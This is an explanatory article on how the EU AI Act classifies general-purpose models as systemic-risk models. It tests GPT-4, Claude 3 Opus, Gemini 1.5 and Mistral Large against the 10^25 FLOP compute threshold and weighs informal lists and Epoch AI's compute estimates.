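# Which large language models count as systemic-risk models under the EU AI Act: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 and Mistral Large as test cases

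## What the EU means by a systemic-risk model

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages until August 2028. Most of the Act deals with AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants, but Chapter V deals with the large models on which companies build those products. The chapter gives duties to every company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, mostly about documentation and copyright, and extra duties to the companies behind the most advanced models. The Act calls each of these advanced models a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", shortened here to "systemic-risk model".

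Systemic-risk models can be confused with "high-risk AI systems", a separate category defined by how a system is used, for example in recruitment or credit scoring. The systemic-risk classification depends on the model itself, regardless of how it is used.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Omnibus postponed the rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, but it did not change the classification of systemic-risk models. The European Commission's *Article 51* page shows the text as of 27 July 2026 and labels amended passages, and the classification rule has no such label. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke, has the same relevant definitions, extra duties and dates that the Commission published before the amendment.

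### The terms

The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many downstream products. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before market release.

That definition contains no numerical threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) provide a rule of thumb. A model counts if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model above that threshold may still not count if its abilities are narrow, and a versatile model may count even if it is below the threshold. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European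 Union can interpret the Act with authority. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so providers have good reason to follow them.

A model is also different from the product built around it. The classification concerns GPT-4, which is a model, rather than ChatGPT, which is an AI system that adds a user interface and other components.

A provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether paid or free. Placing a model on the market means first supplying it in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. The supply can be a download, a cloud service, a finished app or an API (an interface through which other companies' software uses the model). Internal use also counts if the company needs the model to deliver a product or service to others in the EU. The company's home country makes no difference,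 so a Californian firm that sells access to its own model in Germany is a provider. Buying licences for its staff does not make a German employer a provider.

Article 3(65) of the AI Act sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, through the products that other companies build on the model. The European Commission gives risks to fundamental rights and safety, and loss of control over the model, as examples.

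Whether a model counts as a systemic-risk model depends largely on whether it has "high-impact capabilities", a term defined in Article 3(64). To have them, a model must do at least as well as the most advanced general-purpose models, going by the capabilities "recorded" in those models. The test is therefore a comparison between models, and a model can meet it without evidence that it has harmed anyone. Good safeguards do not normally take a model out of the category, because the European Commission's view is that a model still presents systemic risk when its provider relies on safety measures to reduce that risk.

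Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A FLOP is a single operation on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, counts pre-training (the long first phase, in which a model learns from bulk data), the generation of synthetic training data, and fine-tuning toward the total. The threshold for systemic-risk models is 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the 10^23 that the European Commission treats as typical for a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets).

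### Two routes into the category

Article 51(1) has two conditions, and a model needs to meet only one.

Under Article 51(1)(a), a general-purpose AI model counts as a systemic-risk model if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". A model is presumed to have these capabilities under Article 51(2) if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A regulator does not have to test the model first, and the provider bears the burden of arguing otherwise.

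Under point (b), the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. The Commission must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those under point (a), based on the criteria in Annex XIII, such as the number of users. This route is for models that may pose systemic risks even though their training compute was below the threshold.

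Only point (b) involves a decision. Under point (a), a model enters the category automatically when it meets the condition. The provider must notify the Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model meets the condition or the provider knows that it will. The notification only reports a status that the model already has or will soon have under the Act.

A company that reserves enough hardware for a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP can work out in advance that the model will pass the threshold. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 112* justifies the early deadline on the grounds that training takes planning, so providers can know before the run ends. The company may attach a rebuttal to its notification, arguing that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. The extra duties apply from the moment the model passes the threshold, even while the Commission considers the rebuttal.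 If the Commission accepts it, the duties end when it informs the provider; otherwise they continue.

A model can be classified as a systemic-risk model without being designated as one, so GPT-4 could have been in the category since Chapter V began to apply even if the Commission has never designated it. A model's absence from an official list does not prove that it is outside the category, because point (a) does not make membership depend on publication. A provider's failure to notify the Commission does not prove it either, and Article 52(1) allows the Commission to designate a model presenting systemic risks of which it has not been notified.

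Article 51(2) presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP have high-impact capabilities, but it does not presume that models below that threshold lack them. On the wording alone, a model trained with less compute could therefore still fall under Article 51(1)(a). In practice, the Commission does not expect providers of models below the threshold to notify it or carry out the safety and security duties unless it has designated the model. This rule is workable for providers, but it rests on the Commission's stated approach rather than the text of the Act.

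### What the classification adds

All providers of general-purpose AI models must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Some of these duties fall away for models under a free and open-source licence, but that relief ends if the model is a systemic-risk model. Article 55 then adds four duties:

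- The provider must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to provoke dangerous or unwanted behaviour.
- It must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use.
- It must track and document serious incidents and report them, without undue delay, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Commission also counts serious security breaches, such as the theft of a model's parameters.
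- It must maintain adequate cybersecurity for the model and for the physical infrastructure behind it.

Providers can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to systemic-risk models. A provider that prefers another method has to explain to the Commission why that method is adequate.

### The timetable

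The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. For the first year, the Commission could not fine these providers under the Act, and the AI Office promised to treat signatories of the Code as acting in good faith even if they had not yet met every commitment. That period ended on 2 August 2026, and the Commission can now fine a provider up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

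Under Article 111(3), providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with their obligations. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* still give that deadline in a version that includes the postponed dates for high-risk systems. Article 111(3) contains no exemption from Article 51, so an older model can meet the definition of a systemic-risk model today, even though its provider does not yet have to meet the resulting obligations.

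### The four test cases

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, before the EU had agreed on the text of the Act. Google announced Gemini 1.5 on 15 February 2024, beginning with a limited preview of the Pro version. Mistral AI, a French company and the only EU-based developer of the four, released Mistral Large on 26 February. Anthropic, another American company, released Claude 3 Opus on 4 March as the largest of its three Claude 3 models.

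All four models write text and code on a wide range of subjects, and their developers offered them to other companies to build on, so there is little dispute that they are general-purpose AI models. Whether they are also systemic-risk models is disputed. One reason is that their developers have published too little about the training to show whether each model used more than 10^25 FLOP, so outsiders have to rely on estimates. The legal standard also changes over time, because it refers to "the most advanced" models, which are far more capable in late 2026 than they were in early 2024, and because the Commission can change the compute threshold.

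## Informal lists of systemic-risk models and what they are worth

Well before the extra duties began to apply, academics, journalists and consultants were listing the models they thought belonged to the category. An informal classification is a statement by someone other than the Commission or the provider that a model is a systemic-risk model. It has no legal effect, so it cannot bring a model into the category or oblige a provider to do anything.

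A document on an official website may have no official authority. Futurium, an online platform of the Commission, hosts a method for classifying general-purpose models as systemic-risk models, but the method comes from a private consultancy, AI & Partners (Musch, Borrelli and Kerrigan, 2024). Readers can also misread official lists. RTR, the Austrian broadcasting and telecoms regulator, names GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama and Mixtral, but only as examples of general-purpose AI models, a wider category than systemic-risk models.

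### Three claims that the lists run together

Someone who wrote in 2024 that "GPT-4 is a systemic-risk model" could have been forecasting that the Commission would treat it as one, estimating that OpenAI had used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it, or judging that it was dangerous. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, and each can be true while the other two are false.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) call compute a "very crude proxy for risk". They argue that more compute goes with lower loss (the error that training reduces), lower loss with better capabilities, and better capabilities with greater risk, but these correlations are all imperfect. On some tasks larger models did worse than smaller ones, at least for a while, and abilities can appear in jumps while loss falls smoothly. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want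 to misuse it and how well a society's institutions cope with attacks. Heim and Koessler still favour a compute threshold, because a company can calculate the number with little effort before release, but they want regulators to use it as a first filter that picks out models for closer testing.

Models below the threshold may also be dangerous. Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, in *Generative AI in EU law* (2024), argue that models with 10^23 or 10^24 FLOP can be "equally risky" and give GPT-3 and Bard as examples. They add that developers are learning to make smaller models, such as Mistral's Mixtral 8×7B, that perform as well as large ones. They offer no measurement of harm for any of these models, so the examples illustrate the objection but don't prove it. Still, the objection holds if risk depends on more than training compute, even if GPT-3 is less dangerous than GPT-4. Heim and Koessler,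 who defend the threshold, accept that risk depends on more than compute.

A forecast of how the Commission will classify a model can be wrong even when the compute estimate behind it is right, because the Commission may accept a provider's rebuttal. The estimate would be an even weaker guide if, as *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) claims, high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient, and a model must also exhibit systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. Compute above the threshold would then support a finding about capabilities, but systemic risk would still have to be shown. This reading is hard to reconcile with Article 51(1), since point (a) mentions only high-impact capabilities. A provider can raise the absence of systemic risk in its rebuttal.

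### The first names, 2023 and 2024

The Commission gave an early list in its questions and answers of December 2023, which EuPC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reproduces. The Commission said that the threshold captured the most advanced models of the time, "namely OpenAI's GPT-4 and likely Google DeepMind's Gemini". The list came from an official source, so it is not strictly informal, but it had no legal force as a designation because the Act was not yet law.

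The Commission justified the extra duties on providers of models above the line as a precaution, because those models could pose systemic risks and their capabilities were not yet well enough understood. It did not find that GPT-4 was dangerous. Its answer is better evidence of what it intended than of how much compute GPT-4 or "Gemini" used, since it gave no figure for either. Heim and Koessler argue that a regulator who draws the line at 10^25 should do so because it has concluded that models like GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra 1.0 need regulating, and the Commission's answer fits that reasoning. A forecast that the Commission would treat GPT-4 as a systemic-risk model therefore had good support from the start, but a similar forecast for Gemini 1.5 did not, because Google announced that model two months after the Commission wrote about "Gemini".

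Two academic papers from 2024 placed GPT-4 in the systemic-risk category almost in passing. *Navigating the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act for Healthcare* gives "ChatGPT-4 or PaLM-2" as examples of the very few models that might just reach the threshold. PaLM 2 was Google's predecessor to Gemini. *The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* treats "ChatGPT v.4" as a model that fits the definition. Both labels mix up ChatGPT, the product, with GPT-4, the model.

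Heim and Koessler were more careful, separating reported figures from estimates and dating their count. As of July 2024, they counted one model available in the EU with officially reported training compute above 10^25 FLOP: Inflection-2, from the American start-up Inflection AI. For GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Inflection-2.5, they had only estimates, and they cited Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates how much compute developers used. They thought there might be "a handful more".

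### The survey of 76 experts

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) includes a list of models alongside the answers of 76 experts. The researchers gave the experts this list, so its inclusion does not show that the experts agreed on it.

The researchers approached 303 specialists in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and a quarter of them took part. In the questionnaire's introduction, the researchers explained that the survey covered models the Act classifies as having systemic risks, and gave the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. They wrote that these models "likely include" GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5, Claude 3.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and possibly others.

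Respondents assessed 27 measures for providers, such as outside audits before release, protection for whistleblowers and filters on a model's inputs and outputs. They rated how far they agreed that each measure would reduce four kinds of systemic risk, on a five-point scale with extra options for "I don't know" and "not feasible". They also picked the ten measures they thought would work best in combination, and could explain their choices and suggest other measures. None of the main questions was about classifying a model or judging the threshold. In an earlier round, 15 people rated 37 such measures before a workshop in June 2024.

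Uuk and colleagues report 70 to 91% agreement that incident reports and shared security information would reduce risk. Experts could have given the same answers whether they doubted or were sure that Claude 3.5 had passed the threshold, so the survey is not evidence of expert consensus on which models belong to the category.

A survey about classification would also have needed a different sample. Uuk and colleagues chose people for their publications, positions and conference work, and they warn that the results may not generalise to experts as a whole. Industry staff, who are most likely to know how much compute a company used, made up 17.2% of the people approached but only 7.9% of those who answered. Lennart Heim, who co-wrote *Training Compute Thresholds*, was one of the respondents who agreed to be named, so the two papers are not entirely independent sources of expert opinion.

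The list's entry "Gemini Ultra 1.5" appears to merge two models by mistake, since Google released Gemini Ultra in its 1.0 generation and Gemini 1.5 in Pro and Flash versions. If 76 specialists had been checking the list, one of them would probably have pointed this out.

### Press and compliance lists, 2025 and 2026

By February 2025 the names had changed. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large 2, the successor to Mistral Large, among the systems that "have already crossed this line". It cites Epoch AI, whose figures for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra Heim and Koessler had called estimates, but omits that qualification. Its headline also refers to "designations", although the three models are listed because of their compute, not because of any Commission decision. LexisNexis does warn that recent developments, including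 more efficient training, cast doubt on compute as a measure of capability.

A Reuters report of July 2025 is poor evidence that the Commission had a list of systemic-risk models, though it is good evidence that the Commission's guidelines came out. Foo (2025) wrote that the guidelines would help AI models that "it has determined have systemic risks", which suggests that officials had decided which models qualify, but the article names no such model and mentions no decision about one. The phrase "has determined" may be shorthand for the automatic rule in Article 51(1)(a). The article names only companies (Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral), in a sentence that covers both systemic-risk models and "foundation models", by which Foo means general-purpose models more widely. A reader therefore cannot tell whether all five companies had a systemic-risk model.

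In the same month, the consultancy EY (2025) went further, writing in a summary of the Commission's guidance that firms such as OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral had been "specifically cited" as likely to face the new requirements. Foo names the same five companies in the Reuters report but does not attribute the selection to the Commission. EY may have relied on press coverage of this kind, though the match alone does not prove it. The claim needs checking against the guidelines themselves before anyone uses it. Even a correct list of companies would not establish which of their models count as systemic-risk models, because one provider can have models on both sides of the threshold.

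Two compliance documents from 2026 mostly list older models. BAUER GROUP's *Systemic Risk* (2026), a set of unfinished notes from a company that uses these models but does not provide them, lists several that "are or may be considered" to pose systemic risk, without separating settled cases from possible ones. The glossary entry *High-impact / systemic risk (AI Regulation)* (2026), by a compliance specialist, puts the worldwide total at about 25 models in April 2026. It also gives GPT-4 a training compute of around 10^26 FLOP. Heim and Koessler thought in 2024, more than a year after GPT-4's release, that probably no existing model had reached that level. The glossary's figure still correctly places GPT-4 above the EU threshold, but the discrepancy is a reason to treat its other entries with caution.

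### Where the lists agree and differ

| Source | Date | Models named | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, as reproduced by EuPC | December 2023 | GPT-4; "likely" Gemini | Above 10^25 FLOP; capabilities not yet well understood |
| *Navigating the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act for Healthcare* | 2024 | "ChatGPT-4", PaLM-2 | Projected to just reach 10^25 FLOP |
| Heim and Koessler | July 2024 | Inflection-2; GPT-4, Gemini Ultra, Inflection-2.5 | Official report for Inflection-2; estimates for the others, citing Epoch AI |
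| *The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* | August 2024 | "ChatGPT v.4" | Fits the Act's definition, with reference to the compute threshold |
| Uuk and colleagues | November 2024 | GPT-4o, "Gemini Ultra 1.5", Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 405B | "Likely" in scope under the compute threshold |
| LexisNexis | February 2025 | o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large 2 | Above 10^25 FLOP according to Epoch AI |
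| Foo | July 2025 | None; five companies | The Commission "has determined" which models qualify |
| EY | July 2025 | None; the same five companies | Scale and capabilities of their models |
| BAUER GROUP | March 2026 | GPT-4/4o, Claude 3.5/4, Gemini Ultra/Pro, Llama 3.1 405B | "Current knowledge" |
| *High-impact / systemic risk (AI Regulation)* | April 2026 | GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5/2 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large 2 | Above 10^25 FLOP |

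All eight lists that name models include one from OpenAI, and six include GPT-4 itself. Claude 3 Opus appears only in the 2026 glossary. Gemini 1.5 appears there and, under a doubtful name, in the survey. No list includes Mistral Large, although two include its successor. The 2026 glossary comes closest to covering all four test cases, with three, but its figure for GPT-4 is implausible.

Much of the disagreement comes from timing, since a list from 2023 could not include a model from 2024. Most of the lists are also meant as examples, with phrases such as "including" and "possibly others", so we can infer little from a model's absence. Claude 3 Opus had been out for four months when Heim and Koessler made their count, and it could have been among the "handful more" that they did not name.

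In mid-2024, Inflection-2 had the best evidence of any model on these lists, an official report, yet it appears on no other list in the table. The other authors seem to have picked models that their readers would recognise.

Most of the lists apply the compute threshold, and none gives benchmark results or user numbers as the reason for including a particular model. Heim and Koessler and LexisNexis both cite Epoch AI, so where both rely on its estimates they count as one piece of evidence. Uuk and colleagues cite no source for the four models they name, and the Commission cited none for its two. They may also have used Epoch AI's figures, but there is no way to check. An error in one of those estimates would affect every list that relied on it, so the number of lists that name a model is a bad measure of how certain its status is.

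### What a sound judgement would need

An author who classifies a model informally should name the exact version. "Gemini Ultra/Pro" covers several models from different years, and they may not all have the same status. The author should also give the date, because the legal standard changes.

The best evidence that a model passed the threshold is a compute figure from the provider. Without one, an author needs an estimate that states its method and margin of error. Heim and Koessler argue that the exact method of counting compute is not critical, because the compute used for the largest training runs grows about fourfold every year. That is reasonable for a regulator deciding roughly where to set a threshold, but less helpful for a model close to the threshold, where a different way of counting could change the result.

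Predicting how a model will be officially treated requires legal facts as well as the compute figure. The provider must have placed the model on the EU market, and the Commission must not have accepted a rebuttal. For a model below the threshold, the prediction depends on whether the Commission is likely to designate it, and the Commission's own statements and decisions are better evidence of that than any outside list.

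Anyone who claims that a model is dangerous has to examine both the model and its use. Heim and Koessler recommend evaluating what the model can do, then assessing the risks. Novelli and colleagues would also consider the setting in which people use it, the quality of its training and how it interacts with other models. The number of people it affects matters too, and the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) has proposed a way to measure this "reach" as one of several criteria for classification.

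Expert opinion could also help if researchers collected it for this purpose. They would have to give respondents the evidence on each model without showing them a ready-made list, ask separately about compute, official treatment and danger, and publish the disagreements along with the averages.

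## Training compute and the 10^25 FLOP presumption

The compute presumption applies to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 or Mistral Large if the model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Even a provider with complete records has to decide which operations to count.

### What counts toward the total

The annex to the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 explains how to count training compute. As a general rule, a provider should include all compute that has contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. Any compute that directly updates the model's parameters counts. A provider that builds a model from existing ones, for example by merging their parameters, also has to include the compute used to create those models.

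Synthetic data is training material that an AI model has generated. If the data is not publicly accessible, the provider must count the operations used to generate it, including those for samples it discarded. In the Commission's example, a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. Publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt because a provider may be unable to tell it apart from other public data.

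This rule can change the total a great deal. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives the basic figures. A model uses about 2 operations per parameter to process one token (a word or part of a word), and training on that token takes about 6. Suppose a provider uses one model to generate training text for another of the same size, and keeps one token in ten. Each token kept takes about 20 operations per parameter to generate and 6 to train on, so generation accounts for more than three quarters of the compute.

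The Commission also lists compute that a provider may leave out:

- Evaluations and adversarial tests, which measure the model without improving it.
- Exploratory research and failed experiments, if they help only through what the staff learn from them.
- The training of a "parent" model used in distillation, a technique in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another, usually larger one.
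- The training of auxiliary models, such as reward models, which score a model's answers during fine-tuning.
- Calculations that the hardware repeats to save memory.

The exemption for parent models is a weak point. A company could use 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train a parent and 5 × 10^24 to train a smaller model that learns from it. The smaller model would stay below the threshold even if it gained much of the parent's ability, unless the compute used to generate private data for it brought its total up to the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation among the ways companies could get around compute thresholds. But counting the parent's training compute would be difficult. Erben and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably measure how much of it ends up as better data for another model. One public dataset, UltraFeedback, drew on 17 models, many of them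 closed models whose compute is unknown.

The European Commission says its outside experts' work informed the guidelines, but it did not follow them on every point. Erben and colleagues would have excluded the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data, even if the data was private, because a developer can use it to train other models, much like text written by people. They acknowledged that this fits poorly with Recital 111, which names synthetic data generation, and the Commission stayed closer to the recital. A technically sound estimate of a model's compute can therefore differ from the figure that matters legally.

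### Two ways to calculate it

The guidelines offer two methods. The architecture-based method works from the design of the model and the amount of training data. For large language models that use all their parameters on every token, the Commission accepts this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The factor of 6 is the sum of 2 operations per parameter for the forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, and 4 for the backward pass, in which the training program works out how to correct the parameters.

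Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, is a convenient example because Meta published the figures. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Erben and colleagues compare this result with a more detailed calculation that accounts for the long texts used in part of the training. The detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% away from the simple figure. They also estimate that supervised fine-tuning, one of the main stages of fine-tuning, added about 1% to the pre-training compute. Llama 3.1 405B used almost four times the threshold, so none of these refinements affects its status. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, Erben and colleagues would count only the active parameters.

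The hardware-based method starts from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran in seconds, H is each chip's theoretical peak in operations per second, and U is the average share of that peak that the developer achieved. If the number of chips changed during training, the provider calculates each period separately and adds the results.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. The Commission puts the peak of an H100 at 989 × 10^12 operations per second, and Erben and colleagues report that developers usually achieve 20 to 60% of that peak. At 40%, the cluster would have needed about 68 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The largest training runs usually take two to four months, so this duration is plausible and the two methods are consistent here.

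The two methods do not always agree so well. Erben and colleagues compared them on 23 estimates from Epoch AI's database and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. A provider could therefore arrive at 8 × 10^24 FLOP with one method and 1.1 × 10^25 with the other. To reduce the problem, Erben and colleagues proposed that providers report both results and that the regulator use the geometric mean (the square root of their product).

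The Commission lets a provider estimate training compute by any method, as long as it believes the estimate is accurate within 30% and documents its assumptions. This is easier for providers, but it gives a company close to the threshold some room to choose the method with the lower result. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking compute throughout the model's life in case the total later exceeds it. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider must state it in its notification to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describe how it calculated the figure.

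### Estimates for the four test cases

Epoch AI keeps a list of models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. The list runs to mid-2025 and has 33 entries, including all four test cases. The last column of the table divides each estimate by 10^25, which gives the factor by which Epoch AI must have overestimated if the true figure is exactly at the threshold.

| Model | Estimate (FLOP) | How Epoch AI made the estimate | Error that would bring it to the threshold |
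|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Training hardware and duration | 2.1 times too high |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores | 1.6 times too high |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.6 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores | 1.6 times too high |
| Mistral Large | 1.1 × 10^25 | Training cost and the rental price of chips | 1.1 times too high |

Epoch AI labels its compute estimates "high-precision", "low-precision" or "speculative", and its estimates for all four models are low-precision. Its estimate for Llama 3.1 405B is high-precision because that model's parameter and token counts are known. Epoch AI also names 22 models that it believes are below the threshold but cannot confidently rule out.

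GPT-4 has the most room for error. OpenAI reportedly trained it on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, according to a 2023 report that Erben and colleagues cite. As a rough check, the hardware formula shows that the cluster would have needed about 97 days to reach 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is within the usual two to four months. This assumes one-third utilisation and the Commission's peak figure for an A100, 300 × 10^12 operations per second. At the bottom of the usual ranges for utilisation and duration, 20% and 60 days, the total would be only 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP. GPT-4 could therefore be below the threshold even if the chip count is right, but only if the run was both unusually short and unusually inefficient for its time.

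The compute estimate for Mistral Large is so close to the 10^25 FLOP threshold that a small error could put the model on the wrong side. Epoch AI divided the known cost of training the model by the hourly price at Scaleway, a company that rents out chips, then used the hardware formula to convert the resulting chip-hours into operations. Every step adds uncertainty. If Mistral paid less than Scaleway's price, the same money bought more compute. If the cost included staff or failed runs, less of the money went into training the final model.

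Epoch AI's estimate of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP makes Mistral Large a borderline case and does not prove that the model exceeded the threshold. A small difference in utilisation could put the model below it. If the estimate assumes 50% utilisation, the same chips running for the same time at 45% would have performed only 9.9 × 10^24 operations. The total counted under the Act could also be higher than the estimate if Mistral generated private synthetic data with compute that the cost figure leaves out.

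The Commission allows a 30% margin of error in compute estimates. If OpenAI reported 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 with that accuracy, the true figure would be at least 1.5 × 10^25, safely above the threshold. For Mistral Large, the same margin around 1.1 × 10^25 runs from 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25, so Mistral could meet the Commission's accuracy standard and still not know for certain whether its model is above the threshold.

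### How reliable are estimates from benchmark scores?

Epoch AI estimated the training compute of Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro less directly, from their scores on benchmarks such as MMLU (exam questions on many subjects) and GPQA (difficult science questions). For each benchmark, it fitted an S-shaped curve relating compute to score, using models whose training compute was known. It then used each curve to find the compute that matched the model's score, and took the median across the benchmarks.

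To test the method, Epoch AI repeatedly left out models whose compute it knew and estimated their compute as if it were unknown. In one round it left out the whole Llama 3 family.

| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Estimate divided by truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
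| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 family, lowest compute | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 family, middle | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 family, highest compute | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 |

Epoch AI reports an average error of a factor of 2.2 across all its data, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0, and advises readers to treat such estimates as "fairly speculative". Dividing 1.6 × 10^25 by 2.2 gives 7.3 × 10^24, so an average error could put Claude 3 Opus or Gemini 1.5 Pro below the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

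As an illustration, a model whose training compute is estimated at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP has about a 68% chance of actually being above the 10^25 threshold. This assumes that the method is as likely to overshoot as to undershoot, and that its errors are log-normal, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. An average error of a factor of 2.2 then corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.99 in natural logarithms. The estimate is 1.6 times the threshold, and the natural logarithm of 1.6 is 0.47, which puts the estimate just under half a standard deviation above the threshold.

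That may be too generous, because five of the seven test estimates were too high. The geometric mean of the estimates' ratios to the true figures was about 1.4. Correcting for this would reduce 1.6 × 10^25 to about 1.1 × 10^25, and the chance of exceeding the threshold to little better than even. Seven tests are too few to establish a bias, especially as one Llama model appears twice. But the two errors that matter most for the classification were both overestimates. Qwen-2.5 72B and the middle Llama model were below the threshold, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 and 2.0 × 10^25 for them, figures on either side of the 1.6 × 10^25 estimated here.

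The age of a model can also distort the estimate. Developers learn over time to get better scores from the same compute, so the method tends to overestimate the compute of models that are more efficient than those used to fit the curves, and to underestimate that of less efficient ones. Epoch AI tried to limit this error by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It declined to apply the method to Gemini 2.0 Pro, a later model, because the estimate would probably have been too high. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro are closer in time to the models used to fit the curves, so it is hard to tell whether any remaining error makes their estimates too high or too low.

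The figure for Claude 3 Opus has some additional support, because Epoch AI says the model is "known to be similar in training compute to GPT-4", although its list gives no source. If that is right, Claude 3 Opus was probably above the threshold, because GPT-4 probably was. The list has no similar comparison for Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose estimate depends on benchmark scores alone.

### The case for a compute threshold

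Much of the uncertainty about individual models' training compute affects only outsiders, because a provider knows how many chips it used and for how long. The Commission concedes in its guidelines that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, but it values having a single number that reflects both the size of a model and the amount of training data.

Another advantage of using compute is timing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) accepts that regulating by capabilities and risks would be more direct, but developers often discover what a model can do only after training or even releasing it. By contrast, Erben and colleagues think a developer typically knows one to three weeks before the main training run that its model will pass the compute threshold. They admit that a notification at that stage reveals little about risk, since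 the model does not yet exist. The notification helps the Commission prepare for an evaluation but cannot replace one.

Supporters also argue that outsiders can verify compute. Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator could compare the results of both methods, ask cloud companies for usage records and protect employees who report violations, but these are mostly proposals. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, where the EU would need the cooperation of other governments or companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that no existing regime has an independent technical way to check whether a company has reported its training compute accurately or disclosed all its relevant training runs. The Commission can demand documents from a provider, but a provider that falsified them consistently would be hard to catch.

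The main argument for the presumption is that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. In Erben and colleagues' data on 231 language models, larger training runs led to lower loss. Compute also helps predict a model's average performance across many tasks, though it predicts performance on any single task poorly. This relationship is strong enough to justify a presumption that providers can rebut.

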